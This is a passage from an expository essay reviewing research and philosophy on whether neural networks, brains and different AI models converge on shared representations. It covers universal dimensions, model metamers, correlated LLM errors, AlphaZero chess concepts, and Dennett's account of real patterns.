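| Training task (9) | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random starting point, no training (20) | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In the trained networks, most dimensions scored close to zero on both measures, and a small group scored high on both. Hardly any were brain-like but found in only a few networks. The last column is included because high-variance components tend to recur in other networks anyway, which explains a good part of the correlation but not all.

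The correlation was highest in the untrained networks, so a high correlation isn't by itself a sign of learning. The trained networks differed in that their universal dimensions had much higher brain similarity. The universal dimensions of untrained networks mostly tracked things like broad gradients of brightness. In the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs of people, sports, animals and food. The similarities between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with the similarities between their captions, as represented by a language model. This correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the universal dimensions of untrained networks.

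Some dimensions may score high on both measures simply because they are easier to predict from anything. With 872 photographs, a regression will recover a simple contrast, such as indoors versus outdoors, more reliably than a subtle one, whether it starts from a network or a brain. Chen and Bonner found much the same pattern when they matched dimensions one to one without any regression weights, so the flexibility of regression is an unlikely cause. Subtle dimensions might still do better with more photographs.

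### How small is the shared core?

Chen and Bonner also reduced each network to its ten or five most universal dimensions and repeated an ordinary RSA against the visual cortex. The trained networks' scores did not fall, and on average they rose slightly. This result does not by itself show that networks and brains have only about ten dimensions in common.

Ten dimensions are enough to reproduce a network's RSA score, but RSA barely registers low-variance dimensions, as Mineault notes, and human brains seem to share many of these. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* reports that visual information is spread over a very large number of dimensions, with variance falling steadily across nearly four orders of magnitude of them, and that different people share these dimensions once their responses have been aligned. It also reports that methods that look only at the most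 prominent dimensions miss the vast majority of what the cortex encodes about an image. Ten dimensions are therefore far too few to describe what two people's visual systems have in common. It is not yet known how many of the weaker dimensions networks also share.

### Counting shared dimensions in 162 models

In their 2026 study of 162 vision models, Mahner and colleagues defined dimensions by the objects they group together. They took each model's second-to-last layer and calculated the similarity of every pair among 22,248 photographs, 12 for each object in THINGS. They then looked for a table $W$ of non-negative weights, with a row for each photograph and 50 columns, that reproduces the table of similarities $S$ as closely as possible:

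$$S\approx WW^{\top}$$

Each column is a dimension. As in the odd-one-out map, two photographs count as similar if they have high weights on the same dimensions.

Mahner and colleagues compared two models by pairing their dimensions one to one in the way that maximized total agreement. They measured a pair's agreement as the squared cosine of the two columns of weights. For example, if one model's "bird" dimension has a weight of 1 for the robin and the sparrow and 0 for the trout and the oak, and another model's "animal" dimension has a weight of 1 for all three animals and 0 for the oak, their squared cosine is 4/6, or 0.67. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its partners in the other 161 models. Columns without negative numbers overlap a little even by chance, so the team shuffled the photographs to measure chance agreement and corrected the scores for it.

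The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Two runs of the procedure on the same model agreed only at about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached 64 per cent of the achievable maximum. Most models had some widely shared dimensions and some specific to that model.

Online raters then looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared a concept, a look, both or neither. The raters saw no pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4 per cent of the most universal, 80 per cent of which involved a concept. Universal dimensions also responded much more similarly to different photographs of the same object than private dimensions did.

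Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting both macaque IT responses (a correlation of 0.74 across models) and people's odd-one-out choices (0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted 42 per cent of human choices on average, and the less universal half predicted 37 per cent. Guessing would get 33 per cent, and the ceiling is about 67 per cent. The difference between the halves is reliable, but even the more universal half covers only about a quarter of the distance from guessing to the ceiling.

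Universality had no detectable relation to a model's number of parameters (correlation 0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). Architecture made no significant difference among 64 models trained on the same task, and six models trained on ImageNet scored no lower on universality than six trained on a much larger version of it. Mahner and colleagues conclude that universality is a general property of learned visual representations rather than the product of any one design choice. However, several of the comparisons, such as a test of training objectives with only nine models, are too small to rule out a moderate effect.

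Narrow training did seem to lower universality. The study included 25 networks with the same design and training images, each trained on a different visual task, from removing noise to naming objects. Their average universality ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across task types, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Among the 25, networks trained to recognise objects or scenes scored highest. In a separate comparison, a network trained only on faces scored 0.056, while networks trained on varied objects scored 0.102 to 0.106. These results roughly fit the hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which they restrict to systems with broad training. They also expect agreement to keep growing as models become more capable, but it did not among these models.

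Removing a private dimension damaged the reconstruction of a model's similarity structure about as much as removing a universal one. The features that vision models share are largely ones that people use, as they would be if models agreed with each other and with people. But the other findings fit partial agreement better, with each model resembling people in part and differing from them in its own way.

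The choice of images and models makes overlap with human concepts more likely. THINGS consists of everyday objects that people have names for, and as Mahner and colleagues acknowledge, the models were mostly built for tasks that people find useful. Dimensions for food and animals might recur less often with satellite images or in networks built for other purposes.

### Images and sentences on which models agree

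Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, varied the stimuli instead of splitting up the representations. They developed a method for finding stimuli on which models' representations agree more or less closely, and applied it to language and vision. If models resemble the brain because of what they share, they should resemble it more on stimuli where they agree more with one another. Mahner and colleagues cite this study and Chen and Bonner's as evidence that structure shared by models matches human visual cortex better than structure specific to one model.

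Hosseini and colleagues go further and claim that models match brains because both have converged on the same representations. It is hard to establish this causal claim by choosing stimuli. A clear photograph of a single dog may produce similar representations in every model and a reliable response in every brain just because it is unambiguous. Still, the finding adds to the evidence that models agree more with people where they agree more with each other, and it extends that evidence to language.

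### Shared features that people do not use

A feature that models share is not necessarily one that people use. Chen and Bonner give the example of networks trained to count the red pixels in an image. These networks would all share a dimension for the count, but it would be almost useless for predicting brain activity. Chen and Bonner also found this pattern in real untrained networks, where some dimensions recurred in every copy but were much less brain-like.

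Ordinary trained networks may also have features that people do not use, including the brittle ones that Mineault, citing Ilyas and colleagues (2019), thinks may make networks less robust than brains. If different networks learn the same brittle features, then models share features that people do not use; otherwise, these are more examples of dimensions specific to individual networks.

Both studies of universal dimensions could miss features that models share but people don't use, because in natural photographs these may be closely correlated with features that people do use. Artificial images can vary one without the other.

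### Noise that a network treats as a bird

Mixing red and green light in the right proportions produces a colour that people can't distinguish from pure yellow. Physically different stimuli that look the same are called metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, created the equivalent for networks, which are images or sounds that a network represents in almost exactly the same way as a natural one. The procedure for an image is:

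1. Record the network's representation of a photograph, say of a bird, at one layer.
2. Start from an image of random noise and calculate how far its representation is from the photograph's.
3. Adjust the pixels slightly to reduce the difference, leaving the network unchanged, and repeat until the two representations nearly match.
4. Check that they match far better than those of two random photographs do, and that the network gives both images the same label.

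Two images that match at one layer also match at every later layer, because each layer receives only the previous one's output. Their pixels can still differ in any way that doesn't affect the matched layer's output. If the network discards only what people ignore when they recognise objects, a person should also see a bird in the finished image.

Feather and colleagues asked people to sort the images into 16 categories. People did well on metamers made from early layers but were close to chance on those made from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. This held for ten networks trained to name objects, including the ones then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of neural prediction. It also held for networks trained without labels, networks trained to rely less on texture, and two networks trained to recognise spoken words, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

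Training networks to resist adversarial attacks made their metamers considerably easier to recognise, though they remained much harder to recognise than natural images. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. But resistance to attack can't be the whole explanation, since among 25 networks trained this way, the most resistant did not have significantly more recognisable metamers.

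Feather and colleagues found that how well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good guide to how well people recognised them. When people couldn't recognise an image, other networks often couldn't either. If all networks ignored the same things, a noise-like image made to pass as a bird in one network would pass as a bird in the others, and only people would fail to see it. Much of what a network wrongly ignores is therefore specific to that network, which fits the view that each network agrees with people partially and in its own way.

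The networks predicted neural responses to natural images well, and a failure on images that nobody ever encounters is weak evidence of how they handle real photographs. The failures do count against the claim that a network has the human concept of a bird, because someone who has that concept does not apply it to noise. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, and the experiment does not show whether today's largest models would do better.

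### The same wrong answers

Two accurate models will agree on most questions merely because they both know the answer, so their mistakes are more informative. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong option:

| Source of the answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random errors |
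|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more, but more accurate models also agreed more, independently of both factors. The Helm regression predicts that two models from different companies will choose the same wrong option 74 per cent of the time if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52 per cent if each is one below. On the Hugging Face data the difference is much smaller, 45 against 39 per cent. Some pairs may be less independent than they look. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that they are related.

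More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong on a legal benchmark, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though for 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model was right.

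If models agree more on their errors as they become more accurate, their answers are converging, but not necessarily their representations. The agreement also has some mundane explanations. Accurate models fail mainly on hard questions, where one wrong option may be especially plausible, and on questions where the official answer is mistaken. When models give the same correct answer to a question of the second kind, it is counted as a shared error.

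The multiple-choice data can't show whether people would make the same mistakes as the models, though people who write such questions usually choose wrong options that will tempt other people. If human test-takers pick the same wrong options, the shared errors are evidence that models agree with people as well as with each other. If not, the models agree only with each other.

Two pieces of evidence favour the latter. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's responses did. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the models' ratings with their own. For models of average accuracy from different companies, deviations from the human rating correlated at about 0.65. This number probably overstates the models' shared bias.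 If a human rater is unusually harsh on one résumé, every model will appear too generous on it, and the deviations will correlate even if the models have no errors in common. Comparing the models with several independent raters would reduce this problem.

### Chess concepts without human games

Nearly all of these models learned from photographs people took or text people wrote, so their resemblance to people may come from the data. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned instead by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations.

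McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether a regression could predict human chess concepts from AlphaZero's internal activity. It predicted many of them accurately, although AlphaZero had trained without human games or any reward for humanlike play. Many of these concepts became predictable at around the same point in training, when AlphaZero's knowledge of openings was also developing quickly. They also split the network's activity into non-negative factors, without specifying any concepts in advance, and could interpret several of the factors in human terms.

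This is some of the best evidence that a model can resemble people without human data. People and programs play chess by the same rules, which apparently make certain ideas useful to both. A successful regression of this type shows that the information is present, but not that the program relies on it. The result also comes from a single system, so it supports agreement between models and people but can't show whether models agree with one another.

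### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero learned

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that the program has and people lack. They defined a concept as a direction $v$ in the network's representation space and found candidates by comparing the continuation that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse ones that its search had rejected. They looked for a vector with few non-zero entries such that

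$$v^{\top}z_t^{+}>v^{\top}z_t^{-}$$

at each step $t$, where $z_t^{+}$ is the representation of the position reached in the chosen continuation and $z_t^{-}$ that of the position in a rejected one. Such a concept increases along the line that AlphaZero prefers. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed.

Most candidate concepts were not useful, so the team applied two filters. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to a weaker player. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the full version in positions that illustrate the concept. The team trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For the concepts they kept, training on these positions worked better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

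The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and found the main directions of variation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it better than the same number of human ones. This filter removed a further 27.1 per cent. It compares only games, so a concept that passes may still be one that grandmasters understand but that seldom comes up in human play.

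Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They first solved one set without help, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
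| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In one puzzle, for example, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it elsewhere, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The advanced pawn left the opposing king slightly exposed, just enough for AlphaZero to come out ahead several moves later by giving up its queen for a knight and a bishop. Strong players know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice queens, but they were unfamiliar with combining the two in a position where doing so goes against the usual principles. A grandmaster described the idea in another puzzle for the same concept as useful but "not natural".

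Schut and colleagues tested four grandmasters on about a dozen puzzles each per stage, and they present the result as a proof of concept. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may have learned only to look for stranger moves. The study used random training positions as a control for the earlier version of the program, but it had no comparable control for the grandmasters. If a second group had studied other AlphaZero games and improved as much, the specific concepts would explain little of the improvement.

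AlphaZero therefore seems to have learned much of what human players know and some things they don't, although people can learn at least part of the rest. This suggests that as systems scale, their agreement with people might stop rising once they pass human skill, because what they learn from then on has no human counterpart. Models would still agree with each other past that point if an independently trained engine of similar strength shared AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. If its concepts were different, each model would match people in part and depart from them in its own way. The teaching test can't distinguish these possibilities because it used an earlier version of AlphaZero, but the same method could be applied to a separately trained engine.

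## Does agreement show that patterns exist independently of the observer?

Nobody taught AlphaZero the chess concepts it shares with grandmasters, so it is natural to think those concepts were already in the game. Huh and colleagues make a similar inference about the world. If networks trained on data as different as photographs and sentences come to group things in the same way, the grouping presumably reflects what the data have in common, which is the world they record.

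### From agreement to reality

Philosophers of science have long debated a similar inference. Convergent realists, who think that science is approaching the truth, often argue that the success of mature theories would be a miracle if those theories were not at least roughly true. Critics reply that successful theories have turned out to be wrong. For example, nineteenth-century physicists made accurate predictions about light with theories based on a substance called the ether, which does not exist.

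The inference from networks relies on agreement as well as success, so it resembles an argument from several witnesses. Witnesses who tell the same story are convincing if they have never met, and much less so if they all read the same newspaper. In terms of probability, agreement multiplies the odds that a pattern exists outside the observers by

$$\frac{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{the pattern is in the world})}{P(\text{agreement}\mid\text{it is not})}$$

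Suppose the probability that a vision model and a language model both group robins with sparrows is 0.9 if the two birds really belong together and 0.1 if they don't. Agreement between the models then multiplies the odds that the birds belong together by nine. But if caption writers call both of them "a bird" and photographers frame them in the same way, the models might agree with probability 0.8 even if the birds don't belong together. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, so it provides almost no evidence.

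In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2021) proposed a bolder version of the realist idea, that most of the high-level concepts people use are "natural". A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know only a few things about it, such as its temperature. According to the hypothesis, the information that matters far away from a system is, for most systems, much smaller than the system's full description. Human concepts, on this view, are these short summaries, and a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same ones. Wentworth adds in a set of slides that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

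Wentworth's project aimed to develop an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would identify the abstractions in an environment. With it, researchers could compare a network's abstractions with those in the environment instead of with another network's.

Differences in how people form abstractions are awkward for the natural abstraction hypothesis. A reader commenting on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that people form different abstractions across languages, cultures and academic fields, even though all human brains have nearly the same design.

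*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for the weaker claim that learners under similar pressures may arrive at similar concepts, which may still depend on how the learners are built. It draws an analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both needed to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine. Squid and octopuses, which have no spine, hunt in the same water and look quite different.

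In the post's example, ordinary image classifiers agree with people about photographs of apples, but an adversarial attack can make them confidently report a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. To fool these classifiers, an attacker had to make changes that people could interpret, such as adding a dark outline that turned a cloud into a mountain. The humanlike concept required a particular design as well as the data.

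One commenter on the post replies that the distinction matters much less if the pressures are universal. Any learner has to predict well with limited time and memory, so a concept that follows from those constraints alone would be natural in Wentworth's sense. That seems right, but training on several resolutions is not a universal pressure. Another reader notes that whether things form a cluster depends on how one describes them. Colours that are close together when measured by red, green and blue content can be far apart when measured by hue, saturation and lightness. Two learners may therefore agree on clusters only because they happen to describe things in similar ways.

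### Dennett's account of real patterns

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to call a pattern real without claiming that every good observer must find it. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) is mainly about whether beliefs exist, but it begins with printed dots. Each frame has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, which produces five black bars. Dennett then added random noise, varying the amount between frames.

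Sending someone a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. By Dennett's definition, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than that, whether or not anyone ever finds it. For the bars, the shorter description is the rule plus a list of exceptions. If each dot has a probability $p$ of being the wrong colour, the most efficient list takes on average about

$$900\left[-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)\right]\ \text{bits}$$

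| Share of dots with the wrong colour | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 73 |
| 10% | 422 |
| 25% | 730 |
| 50% | 900 |

Below 50 per cent noise, the pattern is real but noisy. At 50 per cent, the rule no longer shortens the description of the frame, so by this test the bars are gone, even though the same program printed the frame.

Observers may still choose different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones and Brown bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple rule and expects many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder for each prediction. Both allow for their errors when they set the odds, and both get rich. Which rule is better depends on how serious mistakes are and how much effort the observer can spare. In an example Dennett borrows from biology, an insect-eating bird tracks individual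 insects, while an anteater averages over an area full of ants.

Brown's pattern includes Jones's, so one could still call Brown's more accurate. Dennett adds a harder case, in which the two men interpret the behaviour of a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs broadly agree but differ in detail, and they sometimes predict different actions. When they bet on these predictions, each man wins some of the time, and neither can use the results to improve. Dennett concludes that there could be "two different, but equally real, patterns" in such a case, with no further fact to decide between them.

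Dennett does not think that every pattern people claim to see is real. Astrologers also see patterns in events, but he remarks that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others.

For Dennett, then, agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for a pattern to be real. Two astrologers can agree about a pattern that predicts nothing, and a single observer can find a real one that everybody else has missed. When two networks group birds the same way, their agreement matters less than whether the grouping helps them predict anything. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* argues that people build everyday concepts by extracting real patterns from sensory data.

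### Rival explanations of agreement

Agreement among networks could have several causes besides the structure of the world:

- **Shared data.** Many vision models learn from the same collections of photographs, and many language models learn from overlapping parts of the web.
- **Human choices in the data.** People decide what to photograph and write about, and they describe it in the categories of their language.
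- **Shared objectives and architectures.** Networks that solve the same training problem with the same kind of machinery may reach the same solution for reasons that have little to do with the world.
- **Selection by researchers.** Developers keep the models that suit their benchmarks and chips, and they drop the rest.

If training data explain the agreement between models, models should group by training data, and their agreement should change on unfamiliar inputs. If objectives or architectures explain it, models should group by those. Selection is the hardest explanation to test because researchers rarely publish the models they abandon, and none of the studies below rules it out.

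### Does agreement follow the training?

Ciernik and colleagues (2024), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, compared 64 vision models on 23 image collections, including everyday scenes, flowers, aircraft and medical scans. They calculated CKA for every pair of models on each collection, then checked whether the pairs that were most alike on one collection were also most alike on another. The correlation between collections averaged 0.76, so the ranking of pairs mostly carried over.

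How well the ranking carried over depended mainly on the training objective, and much less on architecture or size. It was most stable among self-supervised models and least stable between models trained on labels and models trained on captioned images. Ciernik and colleagues suspect that labels and captions tie a representation to the categories they name, which may not suit other images. The models trained on captioned images were also the most similar to one another, whatever their architecture. Both findings suggest that human categories contribute to agreement. However, the study cannot fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because only models trained on captioned images had learned from the largest collections, and none of those models had learned from ImageNet.

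The link between similarity and performance also varied with the images. On ImageNet, many pairs of highly accurate models represented the images very differently, but no such pairs appeared on flowers and other narrow collections. Ciernik and colleagues think varied photographs offer more clues, such as the background, so models can succeed in more ways. They conclude that whether the platonic hypothesis holds depends on the dataset. A trend measured on one set of photographs may not hold on another, but this does not refute the trend Huh and colleagues found, since they grouped models by performance on many tasks.

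Models of physical matter are a useful comparison because their inputs depend less on the choices of photographers and caption writers. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of symbols listing its atoms and bonds, and others receive the coordinates of its atoms in space. The two kinds agreed moderately about small molecules. Agreement was nearly twice as strong between protein models that use sequences and those that use three-dimensional structures.

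The molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so the string of symbols contained most of the information in the coordinates. This nearly matches the one-to-one relation that Huh and colleagues assume in their derivation. The result therefore supports the idea that networks agree across modalities when their inputs carry the same information, but it does not show that they agree when the information differs.

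Models that predicted the energy of materials more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as convergence on a common representation of physical reality. Shared training data could explain part of the trend, because UMA and many of the other models had trained on the collection that the test materials came from. Training on that collection would likely make a model both better at predicting its energies and more similar to UMA. But the trend also appeared within model families trained on the same data, such as three sizes of one model with 31 to 154 million parameters, so shared data cannot explain all of it.

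On familiar materials, training data mattered more than architecture. Two models with different architectures but the same training data resembled each other more than two models with the same architecture but different training data.

Even here, people had some influence on what the models learned. The energies used to train the materials models came from density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating the behaviour of electrons, and nearly all the datasets used closely related versions of it. If the method makes systematic errors, models that accurately reproduce its results will share them.

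### Agreement among models that are wrong

Edamadaka and colleagues also tested the materials models on molecules unlike anything most of them had learned from. Almost all the models predicted energies poorly, but by several measures their representations were more alike than before:

| | Familiar materials | Unfamiliar molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Ranged from weak to strong | Poor in almost all models |
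| Weak models | Differed from one another | Resembled one another |
| Models grouped mainly by | Training data | Architecture |

The models seem to have relied on what their designs had in common and lost the details needed to describe the molecules. The result depends partly on the measure, since agreement on the unfamiliar molecules was lower for close neighbours but higher for the overall layout. It still shows that models can agree because they all lack the same information.

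In the reverse case, one family of models, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but did not resemble the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that its solution works only for a narrow range of molecules, citing a broader benchmark on which Orb V3, a family closer to the consensus, did much better. That interpretation is reasonable, but without the broader benchmark, nobody could tell whether MACE-OFF was too specialised or had found a second good description of the same molecules.

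One comparison suggests how a real feature of the world can produce agreement. Rotating a molecule does not change its energy, and some architectures guarantee that a model's predictions follow this rule. Orb V3 has no such guarantee, but one version of it was trained with a penalty for violating the rule. That version strongly resembled the models with the built-in guarantee, while a version trained without the penalty resembled them only weakly. The symmetry is a fact about physics, but the models did not discover it on their own, because their designers already knew about it and imposed it through the architecture or the training penalty.

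### Similarity that comes with the input

Two models can also look alike because their inputs were already alike. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, a study of models that predict how an environment will change after an action. They trained predictors of identical design in five simulated environments, including a maze and an object-pushing task. Each predictor received its images through a different pretrained vision network. One network had learned from captions, one had learned by filling in hidden patches, four were versions of DINOv2, and the last was a convolutional ResNet.

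Li, Ma and colleagues used the predictor attached to the smallest DINOv2 as a reference. In most environments, the predictors attached to the caption-trained and patch-filling networks became more similar to the reference during training. To check whether this similarity came from the vision networks, the team measured it there and in the predictors after one and ten rounds of training. It was usually lower after the first round than in the vision networks, and it often rose again by the tenth. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks over the same period, so the similarity was not simply carried over from those networks.

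Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have created some new agreement, but the predictors also had the same design and objective, which may explain part of it. The predictor attached to the ResNet remained different from the reference. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but poor performance could explain it equally well, because this predictor was also the weakest, with a success rate of 26 per cent on the pushing task against 90 per cent for the reference. Similarity also did not keep rising steadily when training continued to 50 rounds.

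Brain recordings pose a different version of the problem. *The Platonic Brain* (Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues, 2026) studied 14 EEG-trained networks from five families, using recordings of six people who watched 180 minutes of a television comedy. Because scenes and brain signals both change gradually, an EEG model and a vision model may agree that neighbouring moments are similar even if the brain signal contains nothing about the scene.

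Ordinary shuffling would destroy this smoothness and set the chance level too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one recording in time relative to the other, moving whatever ran past the end back to the beginning. This keeps each recording smooth but breaks the link between them. In one family of EEG models, larger models shared more neighbours with DINOv2, but the score for the shifted recordings rose at about the same rate, so most of the apparent convergence came from smoothness.

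Agreement among the EEG models themselves remained after the correction. The team rated each model by how well its representation predicted standard summaries of the EEG signal, such as its power in different frequency bands. Within each family, models with higher ratings agreed more with models from other families, on both neighbours and CKA. The number of parameters did not consistently predict agreement, so the models converged with capability but not with scale. The choice of rating makes this less surprising, because two models that preserve the same few properties of a signal are likely to resemble each other whether or not they have learned anything deeper about the brain.

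EEG models with higher ratings had higher CKA with language models and, less consistently, with vision models, but their agreement on neighbours showed no reliable trend. For photographs and captions, only the neighbour trend remained significant after correction. The study by Waehner and colleagues is small, so this difference may not hold up, but it is a reason not to treat either pattern as general.

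### Statistics, practice and the senses

Some philosophical objections would apply even if the experiments were perfect. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the evidence of convergence and Huh and colleagues' mathematics but rejects their conclusion about reality. The similarity scores compare relations among items, and the derivation ends in a measure of how often things occur together in the data, so neither requires an ideal object behind the data.

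The paper offers an alternative based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. On this view, categories are useful compressions whose members have overlapping similarities but no single feature common to all. Pictures and words match because people use them together, within limits set by the physical world. Networks would then be converging on a snapshot of human practice, which changes over time.

The mathematical point is correct, because two different worlds that produced the same co-occurrence statistics would lead to the same representation, and we could not tell from it which world is real. But this differs less from the original hypothesis than it seems to. In a footnote, Huh and colleagues allow that their "events" might have no physical meaning beyond labelling the observations, and that the statistics themselves could be the platonic reality.

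The remaining dispute is whether those statistics depend mainly on the world or on what people do. Researchers could test this by training models on texts and photographs from different periods or cultures. If human practices are responsible, the similarities should change with those practices. This explanation is plausible for tools, foods and pets, but less plausible for models of matter, because although people choose which molecules to study, a molecule's energy does not depend on how anyone talks about it.

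In engineering, a representation is an internal encoding that helps a system learn, while in the philosophy of mind, it is about something and can be right or wrong about it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that claims about convergence shift from the first meaning to the second, and that agreement alone cannot support strong conclusions about reality. For example, two identical columns of numbers might both record temperatures or both record share prices, and comparing them would not show which. Knowing what caused the numbers and what people use them for would help. For a network, removing a feature and observing which abilities suffer is therefore more informative than another similarity score.

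Koepke and colleagues base their interpretation on the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who argued that each organism lives in its own perceptual world, or *Umwelt*. A tick perceives mostly differences in temperature and a bat perceives mostly echoes, and their worlds may overlap very little. Koepke and colleagues also cite the psychologist James Gibson, who thought that perception depends on what an animal can do in its surroundings. On this view, vision and language models differ in detail because they receive different kinds of input.

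Different senses can still detect some of the same things. Huh and colleagues discuss William Molyneux's 1688 question of whether a person born blind, on gaining sight, would recognise by eye the shapes they knew by touch. They expect that the person could not do so immediately but would learn the connection easily, and they cite evidence that children born blind who later gained sight learned it quickly. An *Umwelt* therefore need not be closed, at least for shapes, which both sight and touch can detect. Von Uexküll's idea gives a reason to doubt that one set of patterns is right for every observer, but not that patterns exist outside the observer, since the temperature differences a tick detects are real.

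### If the rival explanations failed

Suppose researchers trained networks with different designs and objectives on data from instruments that nobody had aimed at anything in particular. If the networks agreed on unfamiliar inputs and made accurate predictions about them, it would be hard to deny that they had found a regularity that exists independently of any observer. No study so far comes close to meeting all these conditions.

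Even this result would not show that the networks had found the only correct description. Every learner has limited memory and computing power, so all of them might use a useful pattern that needs little of either, as Jones does, instead of a more accurate one. If the networks' representations differed, each might still have captured a real pattern.

Retests of vision and language models found, roughly, that the models agree on coarse structure but not on fine details. This resembles Dennett's two interpreters of Ella, who agree on the general shape but not on every point, and it fits his view better than either extreme. If there were one true representation and better models were approaching it, their agreement on details should also rise, and so far there is no good evidence that it does. If patterns existed only in the observer's mind, it would be hard to explain why separately trained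 models agree far above chance, or why their groupings help them predict new data.

The match is inexact because Dennett's observers have the same data but disagree about which parts are noise. A language model given only the caption "a robin on a fence" has no information about the light in the photograph, so it isn't treating the light as noise. The pairs of vision models that Ciernik and colleagues found on ImageNet are a better example, because both models in each pair process the same photographs and classify them accurately but organise them differently.

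Dennett's view is also compatible with almost any mixture of agreement and disagreement, so fitting the evidence does little to support it. A better test would be to check whether features found in only one model improve that model's predictions on new data. Those that do would be real patterns that the other models lack, and the rest could be noise. In Mahner and colleagues' study of 162 vision models, people saw no common theme in most of the least shared features. Those features could still be real patterns, because Dennett's definition doesn't require that humans be able to see them.
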